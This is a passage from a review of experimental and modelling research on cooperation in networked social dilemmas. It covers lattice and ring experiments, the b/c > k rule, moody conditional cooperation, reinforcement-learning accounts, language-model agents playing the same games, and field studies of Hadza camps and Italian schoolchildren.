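The pupils could not have copied a hub for its high total payoff, as players did in the simulations of Santos and Pacheco. The software divided each neighbour's payoff by that neighbour's number of links before showing it, so that nobody could guess who was well connected. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would copy a hub whose high total payoff they could see. But the pupils paid little attention to the earnings they did see. The neighbours' choices and the pupil's own last choice helped to predict the next choice, a pattern called moody conditional cooperation, while the largest payoff difference in the pupil's neighbourhood did not.

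### Do neighbours who know each other help?

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, gave everybody five neighbours and varied only how many of those neighbours were linked to each other. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each session, 24 people played a public goods game for ten rounds and could contribute up to 10 points per round. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random regular graph with a coefficient of 0.09. Over 23 sessions, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks.

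People did respond to their neighbours, so a lack of response doesn't explain the result. Suri and Watts tested this by replacing four of the 24 players with programs, without telling the others, and placing the programs so that nearly everyone had exactly one as a neighbour. The programs always contributed 10 points in some sessions and nothing in others. People gave more next to a program that contributed and less next to one that didn't, but the effect was about as large on the random graph as in the groups of six. When two people were linked to each other and to the same program, their contributions became more alike. This happened with both kinds of program, so clustering made neighbours more similar without making them more generous.

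In another 20 sessions, the generous programs sat in two adjacent pairs, so some people had two of them as neighbours. These people contributed more than people with none, but less than people with one had contributed in the earlier sessions. Having two guaranteed contributors as neighbours apparently tempts people to take advantage of them. People two links away from the programs gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in sessions without programs. Generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours, but it would have to spread further for the network's overall shape to matter.

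Suri and Watts also re-examined a 2007 experiment in which Cassar compared rings, small-world networks and random networks of 18 people and found significantly less cooperation on the small-world networks. The gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as over the whole game, so they concluded that it came mostly from chance differences in how the groups started.

### Putting b/c > k to the test

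The null results may only reflect payoffs that didn't meet the theory's condition for cooperation. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, a regular graph favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds k, the number of neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, designed two experiments around this rule. They arranged players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour. After each round, players saw what every neighbour had chosen and earned.

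In a laboratory experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 60, so b/c was 6 and k was 2. The groups averaged only 8.4 people, but even on a ring of eight the exact finite-population threshold for b/c is 3. In seven groups the players kept their positions, and in six they were shuffled every round. On the fixed rings, cooperation showed no significant trend over the 50 rounds. In the shuffled groups it declined, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than on the fixed rings (P = 0.039).

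For the online experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people through Mechanical Turk and ran 48 sessions of about 24 people and 15 rounds. They combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours. The table gives the points that a cooperator nets in one round if exactly one neighbour also cooperates:

| Neighbours (k) | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
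| 4 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| 6 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

In the three combinations where b/c is larger than k (the positive entries in the table), cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling and was significantly lower in the final round (P = 0.002). Combinations exactly on the threshold (the zeros) did no better than those below it.

Assortment followed the same division, quickly becoming positive when b/c exceeded k and staying indistinguishable from zero otherwise. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was k or less, but not when it was higher. In shuffled versions of the three favourable combinations, cooperation kept declining in the second half, and fewer people cooperated in the final round than on the fixed rings.

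A preference for higher returns could explain part of this, because b/c is higher on average in the favourable combinations. After Rand and colleagues adjusted for b/c, the difference in final cooperation was only just significant (P = 0.047). The evidence for clustering was much stronger (P < 0.001 after the same adjustment).

The rule fits less well in its details. For 24 people with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 5.5 instead of 4, so b/c = 6 is only just above it. Yet this combination had the highest final cooperation of the three, and b/c = 6 with two neighbours, which exceeds its threshold by the most, had the lowest. With four sessions per combination, the ranking could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that cooperation increases with distance from the threshold. Wang and Su describe the match between theory and experiment as qualitative, which seems fair.

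A match with the theory also doesn't show that people copy successful neighbours, as the individuals in the model do. As the table shows, b/c > k is also exactly the condition under which a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour gets a positive payoff. Rand and colleagues point out that people who cooperate as long as it doesn't leave them worse off than not playing would therefore follow the same rule without copying anybody.

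### Why earlier experiments found nothing

Rand and colleagues used the rule to reinterpret the earlier failures. Some experiments used payoffs that don't reduce to a donation game. For these, they calculated an equivalent of b/c from the general condition for games with two strategies:

(R + T − S − P) / (T + P − R − S).

In a donation game, this expression equals b/c. For the payoffs 7, 10, 0 and 0 of the two Spanish experiments, it is 17/3, or about 5.67. Besides the studies already described, they considered a 2007 experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel and the fixed-network conditions of two experiments on partner choice, one by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis and the other by Wang, Suri and Watts.

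| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours (k) | Is it above k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar, 2007 | 4 | 4 | no |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007 | 5 | 10 | no |
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2010 | 3 | 4 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011 | 2 | 3.25 on average | no |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012 | 2.2 | 5 | no |
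| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |

None of these experiments found stable cooperation on a fixed network, and the theory would not have predicted it in most of them. In four of them, players also could not copy their most successful neighbour because they did not see what their neighbours earned.

The theory predicts that Kirchkamp and Nagel's groups in which each player had four neighbours would cooperate, but they did not. Rand and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which did not tell players the payoffs. Players had to learn the payoffs by experimenting, and random experimenting breaks up clusters of cooperators.

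The Aragón experiment is harder to explain away, because the pupils knew the payoffs and b/c was high enough on both networks. On the network with hubs, the average degree of a random person's neighbour is a better estimate of the threshold than the average degree in the table, but it is only about 4.6 if the links are otherwise random, which is still below the b/c of 5.67.

Rand and colleagues answer that each network was run only once, which leaves two independent observations, and that 17- and 18-year-olds may experiment more than older players. The sample-size argument is only partly convincing. If influence hardly reaches beyond direct neighbours, as Suri and Watts found, a lattice of 625 people contains many neighbourhoods that scarcely affect one another, so one run provides more information than a single independent observation. In the online experiment on rings, the favourable combinations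 involved only about 290 people in 12 sessions. But anything peculiar to the day of the experiment in December 2011 affected all the pupils at once.

Experimenting could matter more. In the favourable online combinations, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time. According to Rand and colleagues, this rate raises the threshold from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. If the pupils switched this often, their 5.67 would be only slightly above the four-neighbour threshold. The rate was 14.1% in the unfavourable combinations, and at that rate the pupils' margin might disappear.

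This defence makes the rule hard to refute. How often people experiment seems to depend on how promising they find the game, so researchers know the rate only after the experiment and can then adjust the rule for it. The Aragón result therefore remains a real exception, though a single one, and a replication with several separate lattices would be more useful than further argument about it.

### Clusters or repeated meetings?

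Direct reciprocity is a rival explanation. If I defect against a neighbour today, that neighbour can defect against me tomorrow, and this threat can sustain cooperation even if the network's shape has no effect. Grujić and colleagues found signs of it. When neighbours were fixed, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the shuffled rounds, where players could not repay one another, this relationship reversed.

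Rand and colleagues reply that repeated meetings are not enough by themselves, because cooperation declined in the earlier experiments and in their own unfavourable combinations even though players kept meeting the same neighbours. But reciprocity also works better when the benefit is large and the neighbours are few. A player who must make one choice for everybody cannot punish a defector without also hurting cooperating neighbours, and each extra neighbour makes this problem worse. Both explanations therefore predict more cooperation toward the top right of the table of combinations, and shuffling removes what both depend on.

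Experiments with separate groups of three could help to distinguish reciprocity from imitation. Players in a triangle have two fixed neighbours each, as on a ring, so reciprocity should work about equally well in both. In the imitation model, however, defectors always earn more than cooperators within a closed triangle, so no benefit would be large enough to sustain cooperation there. Suri and Watts compared closed groups with open networks, but used payoffs for which the theory predicts that cooperation declines on both.

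Li, Jusup and colleagues (2017) provide some incidental evidence for network reciprocity in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*. Chinese students played 50 rounds, either on a fixed ring with two neighbours or with two random partners in each round. The median player cooperated 38% of the time on the ring and 4% with random partners. With four fixed neighbours, the figure was only 9%. After the first ten rounds, cooperation on the ring with two neighbours rose slightly instead of falling.

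Li and colleagues present this as confirming the result of Rand and colleagues. But Li and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, which is a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, equal to the number of neighbours, and the threshold on a finite ring is slightly higher than that, so by the rule cooperation should have had no advantage. The comparison between two and four neighbours fits the theory, but the stable cooperation at b/c = 2 suggests that the threshold isn't sharp or that something else, such as reciprocity, supported cooperation. Li and colleagues ran only two sessions per condition, so their result is open to the same objection as the Aragón experiment.

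### What if people can treat each neighbour differently?

In all the experiments described so far, each participant made one choice that applied to all their neighbours. That suits factory pollution, which affects everyone nearby, but not favours, which people can grant to one friend and refuse to another. Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023) compared the two situations in *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*.

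Groups of 49 students played for 50 rounds on a 7 × 7 lattice, where each student had four neighbours. "Constrained" players had to treat all four neighbours alike, while "free" players could choose separately for each one. The share of free players was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with three groups for each share and 735 people in total. The payoffs amount to a donation game with b = 6 and c = 2, so b/c was 3, less than the number of neighbours.

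Constrained groups behaved as in earlier experiments, starting at about 40% cooperation and then declining. When everybody was free, 73% of choices were cooperative in the first round and about 81% over the whole game. Kobe University (2025) summarised the difference as a rise from 14% to over 80%. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

Free players are in something close to a separate two-person repeated game with each neighbour. They can repay one who cooperates while refusing one who defects, and most of them did play a conditional strategy like this. Their high cooperation at a b/c below k is therefore strong evidence that reciprocity can sustain cooperation where network structure alone cannot. Retaliation does not explain all of it, though, because free players cooperated much more from the first round, before they had anything to repay. They may have been more willing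 to trust their neighbours because they could later stop cooperating with any one of them.

Jia and colleagues found weaker or similar effects in two other games, with another 735 people in each. In the trust game, a player can give part of an endowment to a recipient, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Constrained players handed over 28% on average and free players 84%. In the ultimatum game, a player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Offers in this game rose only from 62% to about 70%. The researchers preregistered their plans for these two games but not for the prisoner's dilemma, for which they had already collected some data.

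In the prisoner's dilemma, groups with a few free players were more unequal than groups with none, because only the free players could adjust to each neighbour. Inequality was lowest and earnings were highest when everybody was free.

### Newer tests

Another way to test for reciprocity is to vary how long the game is likely to last, because the threat of retaliation matters more when the game is likely to continue. The rule b/c > k ignores how long people expect to play, a limitation that Rand and colleagues acknowledge. Easley and Guilfoos (2026) registered a trial in May, *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, in which the game continues after each round with a probability of either 60% or 80%. They planned to run it between 15 June and 31 July with 66 groups arranged in a line, a circle or a cross.

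The registration contains only the researchers' predictions. They expect players to contribute more when the game is more likely to continue, and central players to contribute more than others. They also expect the circle to do best and the line worst. If contributions depend strongly on the probability of continuing but little on the network's shape, that would favour reciprocity, at least in groups this small.

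*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) repeated the ring experiment with language models in place of people. It used the design of Rand and colleagues, in which cooperating costs 10 points per neighbour and each player makes one choice for all neighbours. Fixed networks did not stabilise cooperation among the models. This provides little evidence about whether the result for people holds, but it is a reason not to substitute language models for volunteers in such experiments.

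### Does punishment strengthen the effect?

Li and colleagues tested whether a fixed network and punishment together would support cooperation better than the network does alone. In one version of their ring, players could choose punishment as a third action, in which they lost 1 point and the other player lost 4. Many models predict that this option makes cooperation easier.

The option to punish did not raise cooperation. The median player cooperated 37% of the time with it and 38% without it. People punished in only about 7% of rounds, mostly instead of defecting. Relative to other players, cooperators had fewer cooperating neighbours than on the ring without punishment, and cooperation was still declining in the later rounds. The median payoff per round was 0.58 with punishment and 1.52 without it. People earned 0.62 with random partners, so adding punishment eliminated the material gain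 from the fixed network.

Li and colleagues suggest that punishment sends a mixed signal, since a player who loses 4 points may see it as an attack rather than a request to cooperate. They also warn against generalising from one set of payoffs, and later evidence supports that caution. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) tested 360 versions of the public goods game with 7,100 people. Depending on the version, the chance to punish raised players' welfare by up to 43% or lowered it by up to 44%. The ring experiment therefore shows that punishment can cancel the benefit of a fixed network, but not that it generally does.

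### Who sits at the hubs?

The Aragón experiment assigned people to hubs at random. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead chose who would occupy the hubs in an ultimatum game with 384 students, reported in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*. The game measures fairness rather than cooperation, but they expect the same mechanism to work in a prisoner's dilemma with punishment, because rejecting a low offer also means giving up some of one's own payoff to penalise someone.

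Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders. In every round, each proposer offered all their partners the same share of 100 points, and each responder set the lowest offer they would accept. After 30 rounds, mostly with changing partners, the researchers identified the six responders with the highest demands and called them leaders. Everyone then played 30 rounds on a fixed network in which each proposer had four responders as neighbours. On one network, each responder also had four neighbours. On the other, six hubs had seven neighbours each, and the other 18 responders had three.

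The leaders' positions should matter because they determine the leaders' share of the links. Suppose that leaders reject any offer below 40 and the others accept 20. A proposer who offers 20 keeps 80 from each ordinary responder and gets nothing from a leader, while one who offers 40 keeps 60 from everybody. The higher offer pays better if leaders make up more than a quarter of the proposer's partners. On the regular network, the six leaders have exactly a quarter of the links. On the uneven network, they have 42 of 96 links (44%) at the hubs and only 18 (19%) at the edge.

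As expected, offers were highest when the leaders were at the hubs, averaging 47.9 points, close to an even split. More than 90% of proposers chose an offer close to the one that would have earned them the most given their partners' previous demands. Ordinary responders who shared a proposer with a leader could raise their demands too, because that proposer was already offering more.

Other results fit this account less well. By the counting argument, offers should be lowest when the leaders are on the edge of the uneven network, but they were lowest on the regular one. In another test, 96 students played first on a fixed regular network and then on the uneven one with the leaders at the hubs. Their average offer in the last ten rounds rose from 46.9 to 49.5. Offers on the regular network were therefore already almost as high as in the best arrangement of the main experiment, and by the second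 part the students had 30 more rounds of experience. With only two groups for each arrangement, the experiment is good evidence that fair-minded people have more influence at hubs, but it does not show how much of the improvement is due to the hubs.

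## How do people actually decide what to do next, and can a model reproduce it?

The experiments on fixed networks recorded what each player chose in every round and what their neighbours chose and earned. Researchers can use these records to test whether people copy neighbours who earn more than they do, as most graph models assume.

The best-controlled data come from the 4 × 4 lattices of Arne Traulsen and colleagues (2010). They had 400 people, in groups of 16, play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours each. In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, the software moved everyone to a new position after each round. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, two defectors earned 10 cents each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 40 cents while the cooperator got nothing. Players saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Cooperation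 declined at about the same rate in both conditions. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed these data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* to see how players in the two conditions had made their choices.

### Do people copy the neighbour who earned most?

About 75% of choices matched what the player's highest-earning neighbour had done in the round before, but this is weak evidence of imitation. Defectors nearly always earned the most, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be imitating. To measure how often choices would match by coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of choices but moved the players to random positions, 10,000 times over, so that their new neighbours could not have influenced them. The real match rate was only slightly higher than the shuffled one, although the difference was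 statistically significant (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and p = 0.028 with changing ones).

Players also switched strategies when all four of their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were, which imitation cannot explain. Traulsen and colleagues needed a spontaneous switching rate of around 30% to explain what these players did. The 2012 reanalysis let the rate vary over time, and in its fitted curves the rate was 45% to 49% at the start and about 14% by the last round. Traulsen and Glynatsi point out that much of the theory assumes new strategies appear only rarely.

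Helbing and Yu argued in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the original experiment, that this exploration prevents neighbours from sustaining cooperation, at least within the length of an experiment. Simulations by Grujić and colleagues support this argument. When players always imitated the best earner, cooperators formed lasting clusters on a large fixed lattice, but cooperation died out if neighbours changed. When the simulated players also switched at random as often as people did, the level of cooperation was the same with fixed and changing neighbours, on lattices of 16 and 10,000 players.

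Some of this switching is probably not random. A defector surrounded by defectors may cooperate in the hope that others will follow, and a cooperator may defect because of events several rounds earlier. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) combines imitation with exploration, which it models as trial and reflection. In this model, exploration can promote cooperation if people experiment less when they are satisfied with their payoffs. This agrees with the online ring experiment of Rand and colleagues, in which cooperators among cooperators defected less often when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours.

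### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues first described moody conditional cooperation in their Madrid lattice experiment, and the same pattern appeared among the Aragón pupils. The table gives the probability of cooperating in the next round, estimated from straight lines fitted to the data. The Madrid figures leave out students who cooperated or defected nearly all the time.

| Experiment | Player's last choice | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
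|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 lattices | cooperate | 20% | 55% |
| | defect | 22% | 14% |
| Madrid | cooperate | 38% | 100% |
| | defect | 15% | 5% |

The 100% is largely an extrapolation, since few students can have had eight cooperating neighbours. People who had just cooperated were much more likely to do so again if their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected responded weakly to their neighbours' choices, and if anything in the opposite direction, perhaps because defecting among cooperators earns a high payoff.

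On the 4 × 4 lattices the pattern was much the same whether neighbours stayed or changed. This casts some doubt on the idea that players were repaying particular people, because players in the changing groups could not see how their next neighbours had behaved. The reversal in Madrid's shuffled rounds suggests that they were, but the Madrid students, unlike the 4 × 4 players, were no longer new to the game.

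*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) examined the fixed 4 × 4 groups, the Madrid lattice and the Aragón lattice together. The experiments differed in size, payoffs and wording. The 4 × 4 instructions called the choices cooperative and non-cooperative, while the Spanish ones used colours. Players in all three showed moody conditional cooperation. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched the best-earning neighbour's, but shuffling the players' positions gave about the same result, so there was no sign that players copied that neighbour more often than chance would produce.

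### Did players respond to earnings or to choices?

One finding still supported the standard models. On the 4 × 4 lattices, the further a player's earnings fell below those of the highest-earning neighbour with the opposite strategy, the more likely the player was to switch, and the Fermi function fitted this relationship well.

The 2014 comparison found another explanation for players' apparent response to payoffs. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so the gap to a successful defector is wide. The same cooperator is also likely to switch under the moody rule, which ignores earnings. When Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff gap no longer made a difference. In their simulations, players who followed the moody rule produced most of the apparent response to payoffs, but players who followed the Fermi rule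 did not produce the moody pattern.

A later experiment found a larger role for payoffs. In 2020, Jelena Grujić and Tom Lenaerts had groups of 16 play 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice, with neighbours' earnings visible in one version and hidden in the other. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports that players who could see the earnings did imitate neighbours who earned more, and did so more when the payoff difference was larger. This is stronger evidence than the earlier analyses because the experiment varied the payoff information directly, while they inferred its effect from choices. The result still doesn't support the standard explanation of cooperation, because copying successful neighbours mostly spreads defection where defectors usually earn the most.

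### The observed rule gives the same result on every network

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) replaced the imitation used in the usual models with the moody rule measured in Madrid. Their simulated populations of 10,000 also included players who mostly cooperated or mostly defected.

A well-mixed population in which everybody follows the moody rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Let x be the share who cooperated in the last round. With the Madrid figures, cooperators cooperate again with probability 0.38 + 0.62x, and defectors switch to cooperation with probability 0.15 − 0.10x. The share in the next round is therefore

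x(0.38 + 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.15 − 0.10x) = 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x².

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 49%, 38% and 31% in the next three rounds, and settles at about 21%. This resembles the quick decline in the experiments.

The simulations gave the same long-run level of cooperation in a well-mixed population, on a lattice, on an Erdős–Rényi random graph and on a scale-free network, whatever the mixture of player types. The calculation suggests that this is because players respond so weakly to their neighbours that clusters of cooperators can hardly form. At 21% cooperation, most players have just defected, and these players are slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours do. Averaged over all players, someone whose neighbours all cooperated is only about 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate than someone whose neighbours all defected. The network did affect how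 much each player earned, because earnings depend on the types of a player's neighbours.

This result may not extend to other games, because payoffs enter the model only through the measured probabilities, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues could not predict how these would change in a different game. The Madrid game did not meet the condition b/c > k, and fixed neighbours helped cooperation on the rings where Rand and colleagues did meet it. A fuller model has to explain where the moody rule comes from to predict when people will behave differently.

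Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people. In biological populations, payoffs determine who reproduces, so the ordinary models can still apply.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, looked for a process that would lead people to the moody rule. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players their own version of it, with their own probabilities, and let the players revise these probabilities as they played. The donation game had a b/c of 3, and players had about ten neighbours. Cimini and Sánchez tried seven ways of revising:

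- Under four rules based on comparing payoffs, including the Fermi rule and imitate-the-best, the level of cooperation generally depended on the network. Usually a single set of probabilities took over, and it differed from run to run.
- When players copied a random neighbour, cooperation stayed on average near its starting level.
- When players moved towards whatever would have paid best against their neighbours' last choices, everyone ended up defecting.
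- Reinforcement learning gave about 30% cooperation on every network, and the players' probabilities settled at values close to those measured in people.

In reinforcement learning, players compare their payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff they consider good enough. They become more likely to repeat a choice that earned more than this and less likely to repeat one that earned less. They ignore other players' payoffs and choices. The 30% result required an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If aspirations adjusted to experience, cooperation settled around 20%. When aspirations were set above the payoff for mutual cooperation, players tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting. Cimini and Sánchez could compare their results only with average behaviour, because the data on individual players were too noisy.

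Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, asked whether the same kind of learning could also explain why fixed networks sometimes help. In their version, a player has a probability p of cooperating and updates it after every round. The payoff r is the average over neighbours, A is the aspiration level, and the stimulus is

s = tanh[0.2(r − A)],

which is positive after a satisfying round and negative after a disappointing one. A satisfied cooperator's p moves towards 1 by a fraction s of the remaining distance, and a satisfied defector's p moves towards 0 in the same way. Disappointment has the opposite effect. Players also do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time.

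Suppose that p is 0.5, A is 1, c is 1 and each player has two neighbours. The table shows the new value of p after one round:

| Player's choice | Cooperating neighbours | New p if b = 6 | New p if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| defect | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| | 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

These players are moody conditional cooperators, although they respond only to their own payoffs. After cooperating, they are more willing to cooperate again if more neighbours cooperated, because they earned more. After defecting, they are less willing to cooperate if more neighbours cooperated, because defecting earned them more.

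The table also shows how a fixed ring can help cooperation. With b = 6, two linked cooperators each earn enough to become more willing to cooperate, even if their other neighbours defect. On a fixed ring they meet again in the next round and can keep encouraging each other, while shuffling separates them. With b = 2, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour is disappointed, and even two cooperating neighbours leave p unchanged.

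In simulations of 100 players over 50 rounds, cooperation was higher on the fixed ring than on the shuffled one at b/c = 6 with two neighbours, but not at b/c = 2. Where the fixed ring helped, cooperators tended to cluster, as in the experiments of Rand and colleagues. The advantage shrank with more neighbours. With six neighbours and b = 6, one cooperating neighbour adds only 1 to a player's average payoff, compared with 3 when there are two neighbours, so two players can no longer keep each other cooperating.

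The model therefore explains both the missing network effect in most experiments and the positive result on rings, without assuming that people copy each other. The evidence is still fairly limited. Ezaki and Masuda tried only two values of b/c, so they didn't test whether the effect begins where b/c exceeds k. They chose the aspiration level rather than measuring it, though the effect at b/c = 6 appeared over a fairly wide range of aspirations and error rates.

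The effect probably also requires payoffs to influence choices substantially. Theorists have proved that under weak selection, where payoffs have little influence, if people revise choices that fall short of their aspirations, network structure doesn't affect whether cooperation prevails. Unless defectors aspire to more than cooperators do, cooperation then prevails only if R + S > T + P, which is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma.

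### Norms, fairness and motives

Some researchers doubt that people learn only from what they earn. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) models players who consider what they earned and what the other choice would have earned, and who care about following a social norm. Players give the norm more weight if they have followed it themselves or if their neighbours follow it, especially if both are true.

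The model reproduces the Aragón experiment closely, including the decline in cooperation and the spread between pupils who ended up cooperating often and those who rarely did. But Realpe-Gómez and colleagues simplified it by assuming that the network has no effect, so in this form it can't explain the results on rings. They also conclude that the pupils were close to a critical point, where a group responds strongly to small changes in its circumstances. This conclusion rests on four parameters estimated from large experiments of this one type.

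Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also discuss a rival study by Horita and others, who fitted models to the choices of 100 people playing 20 rounds in groups of four. A model in which players learn only from their own earnings explained the data roughly as well as one in which they follow the moody rule directly. These experiments can hardly separate the two explanations, because players can work out from their own payoff how many neighbours cooperated. An experiment could separate them by hiding this information, for instance by adding a random bonus to each player's payoff.

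Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation*, estimated how much players disliked unequal payoffs, using experiments on networks of 12 to 18 people. The best-connected players received either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. In the ultimatum game, well-connected responders demanded on average 47% of the money with oxytocin and 43% with the placebo. Responders with fewer links, who received no oxytocin, demanded 49% in the oxytocin networks and 47% in the placebo networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the treated players' dislike of inequality spread through the network.

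Their model predicts the size of offers well, but it sets each offer equal to the higher of the two average demands, which comes from the same experiment. The estimated strength of the dislike is also very sensitive to the average demand. Their formula gives 7.8 for a demand of 47% and 24.5 for one of 49%. They apply the same approach to a prisoner's dilemma with punishment but not to one without it, so their work does not directly address the experiments on fixed lattices.

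All these models take people's aims as given. In *Evolutionary dynamics of behavioral motivations for cooperation*, Su and Stewart (2025) let the motives evolve, using a theoretical framework where people trade off different needs and social networks influence the outcome. This addresses why people might come to have certain motives, which is a separate problem from predicting what a particular player does in the next round of an experiment.

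### Can language models stand in for people?

Instead of writing down a decision rule, researchers can ask a language model to choose. Jin Han and colleagues did this in the ring experiment in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*. The models cooperated more in well-mixed groups than on fixed networks, the reverse of the human pattern. They responded less than people do to others' choices, and often fell into a two-round cycle that depended on their own previous choices. A player who alternates regardless of what the neighbours do can't help form a cluster of cooperators or reciprocate.

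Cooperation varied between the models tested, so these results may not hold for others. The study first appeared as a preprint in November 2024, so its findings are about two years old, and models change within months.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found that network structure affected cooperation among language models. The main experiments placed 50 copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on networks and assigned each copy one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types in its prompt. Cooperation was highest on a regular network where each copy had four neighbours, fell as random links replaced regular ones, and was generally in between on a scale-free network. Suri and Watts had found no such differences between networks when people played a public goods game.

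Two features of the design make it difficult to compare the models with people. First, the models could treat each neighbour differently, as the "free" players of Jia and colleagues could, whereas most experiments with people on fixed networks required one choice for all neighbours. Second, the outcome depends heavily on which personalities the researcher writes into the prompts, and there is no obvious way to match them to a group of real volunteers. When pairs of models played each other, the "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the "thinking" types 22%. On the scale-free network, changing only the personalities at the hubs raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

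## Is there evidence outside laboratory games?

In laboratory games, researchers set up the network or the rules for changing it. Outside the laboratory, people already have friends, relatives and neighbours, so researchers can check whether generous people have generous friends. Cooperation in the donation game needs that kind of assortment.

A single survey can show that friends resemble one another, but not why. People may copy their friends, as most graph models assume. Generous people may seek each other out, as in the experiments on partner choice. Or friends may act alike because they live under the same conditions, such as in a camp with plentiful food.

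### Hunter-gatherers

Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, surveyed 205 adults in 17 camps of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Each adult named the people of their own sex they would like to live with in the next camp, which produced 1,263 links. Each also received three sticks of honey to give anonymously to others in the camp, which produced another 426 links. They then played a public goods game with honey sticks and contributed, on average, slightly more than half of what they had.

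Donations varied more between camps and less within camps than they did when the researchers reshuffled them among all 205 people (p = 0.01 for both). Friends also donated similar amounts. For each extra stick a person donated, each campmate they had named donated about 0.13 more, and each person they had given honey to donated 0.21 more. In the gift network, friends of friends donated 0.15 more.

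These slopes roughly measure assortment, which has to exceed c/b for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If people mainly helped the campmates they named, the benefit would have to be more than about 7.7 times the cost, and if they mainly helped those they gave honey to, more than about 4.8 times. Sharing a large kill with hungry neighbours may well reach such a ratio, but the study did not measure it. The slope for campmates is not far from the 0.18 that copying alone would produce on a regular graph with 6.5 neighbours, about the number of campmates people named. That is weak evidence for copying, because choosing similar friends could produce the same slope.

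The resemblance between campmates remained when Apicella and colleagues controlled for differences between camps, so conditions shared by a whole camp cannot fully explain it. They acknowledge that either copying or choice of companions could still explain it. The Hadza did not name generous people more often than others, so they do not simply prefer generous company, though generous people may still prefer one another. The Hadza also change camps throughout their lives, which gives them more choice of companions than players have on a fixed lattice.

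### Do generous people gain friends?

Researchers can test partner choice directly by following the same people over time. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (Samu, Piras and colleagues, 2025) followed 420 pupils aged about ten, in 20 classes in northern Italy. In late 2017, the pupils played a public goods game, a trust game and a dictator game for cinema tickets. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 tokens to give an anonymous classmate. The pupils rated their classmates then and again in May 2018. The researchers fitted a model in which simulated pupils create, keep or drop one link at a time, to estimate which characteristics make a link more likely.

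Generous pupils were no more likely than others to gain or keep good friends, and pupils did not tend to choose friends as generous as themselves. Samu and colleagues suggest this is because friendships in the classes were already established. But only 46% of the good-friend links that existed at either date existed at both, so pupils had plenty of opportunity to choose their friends.

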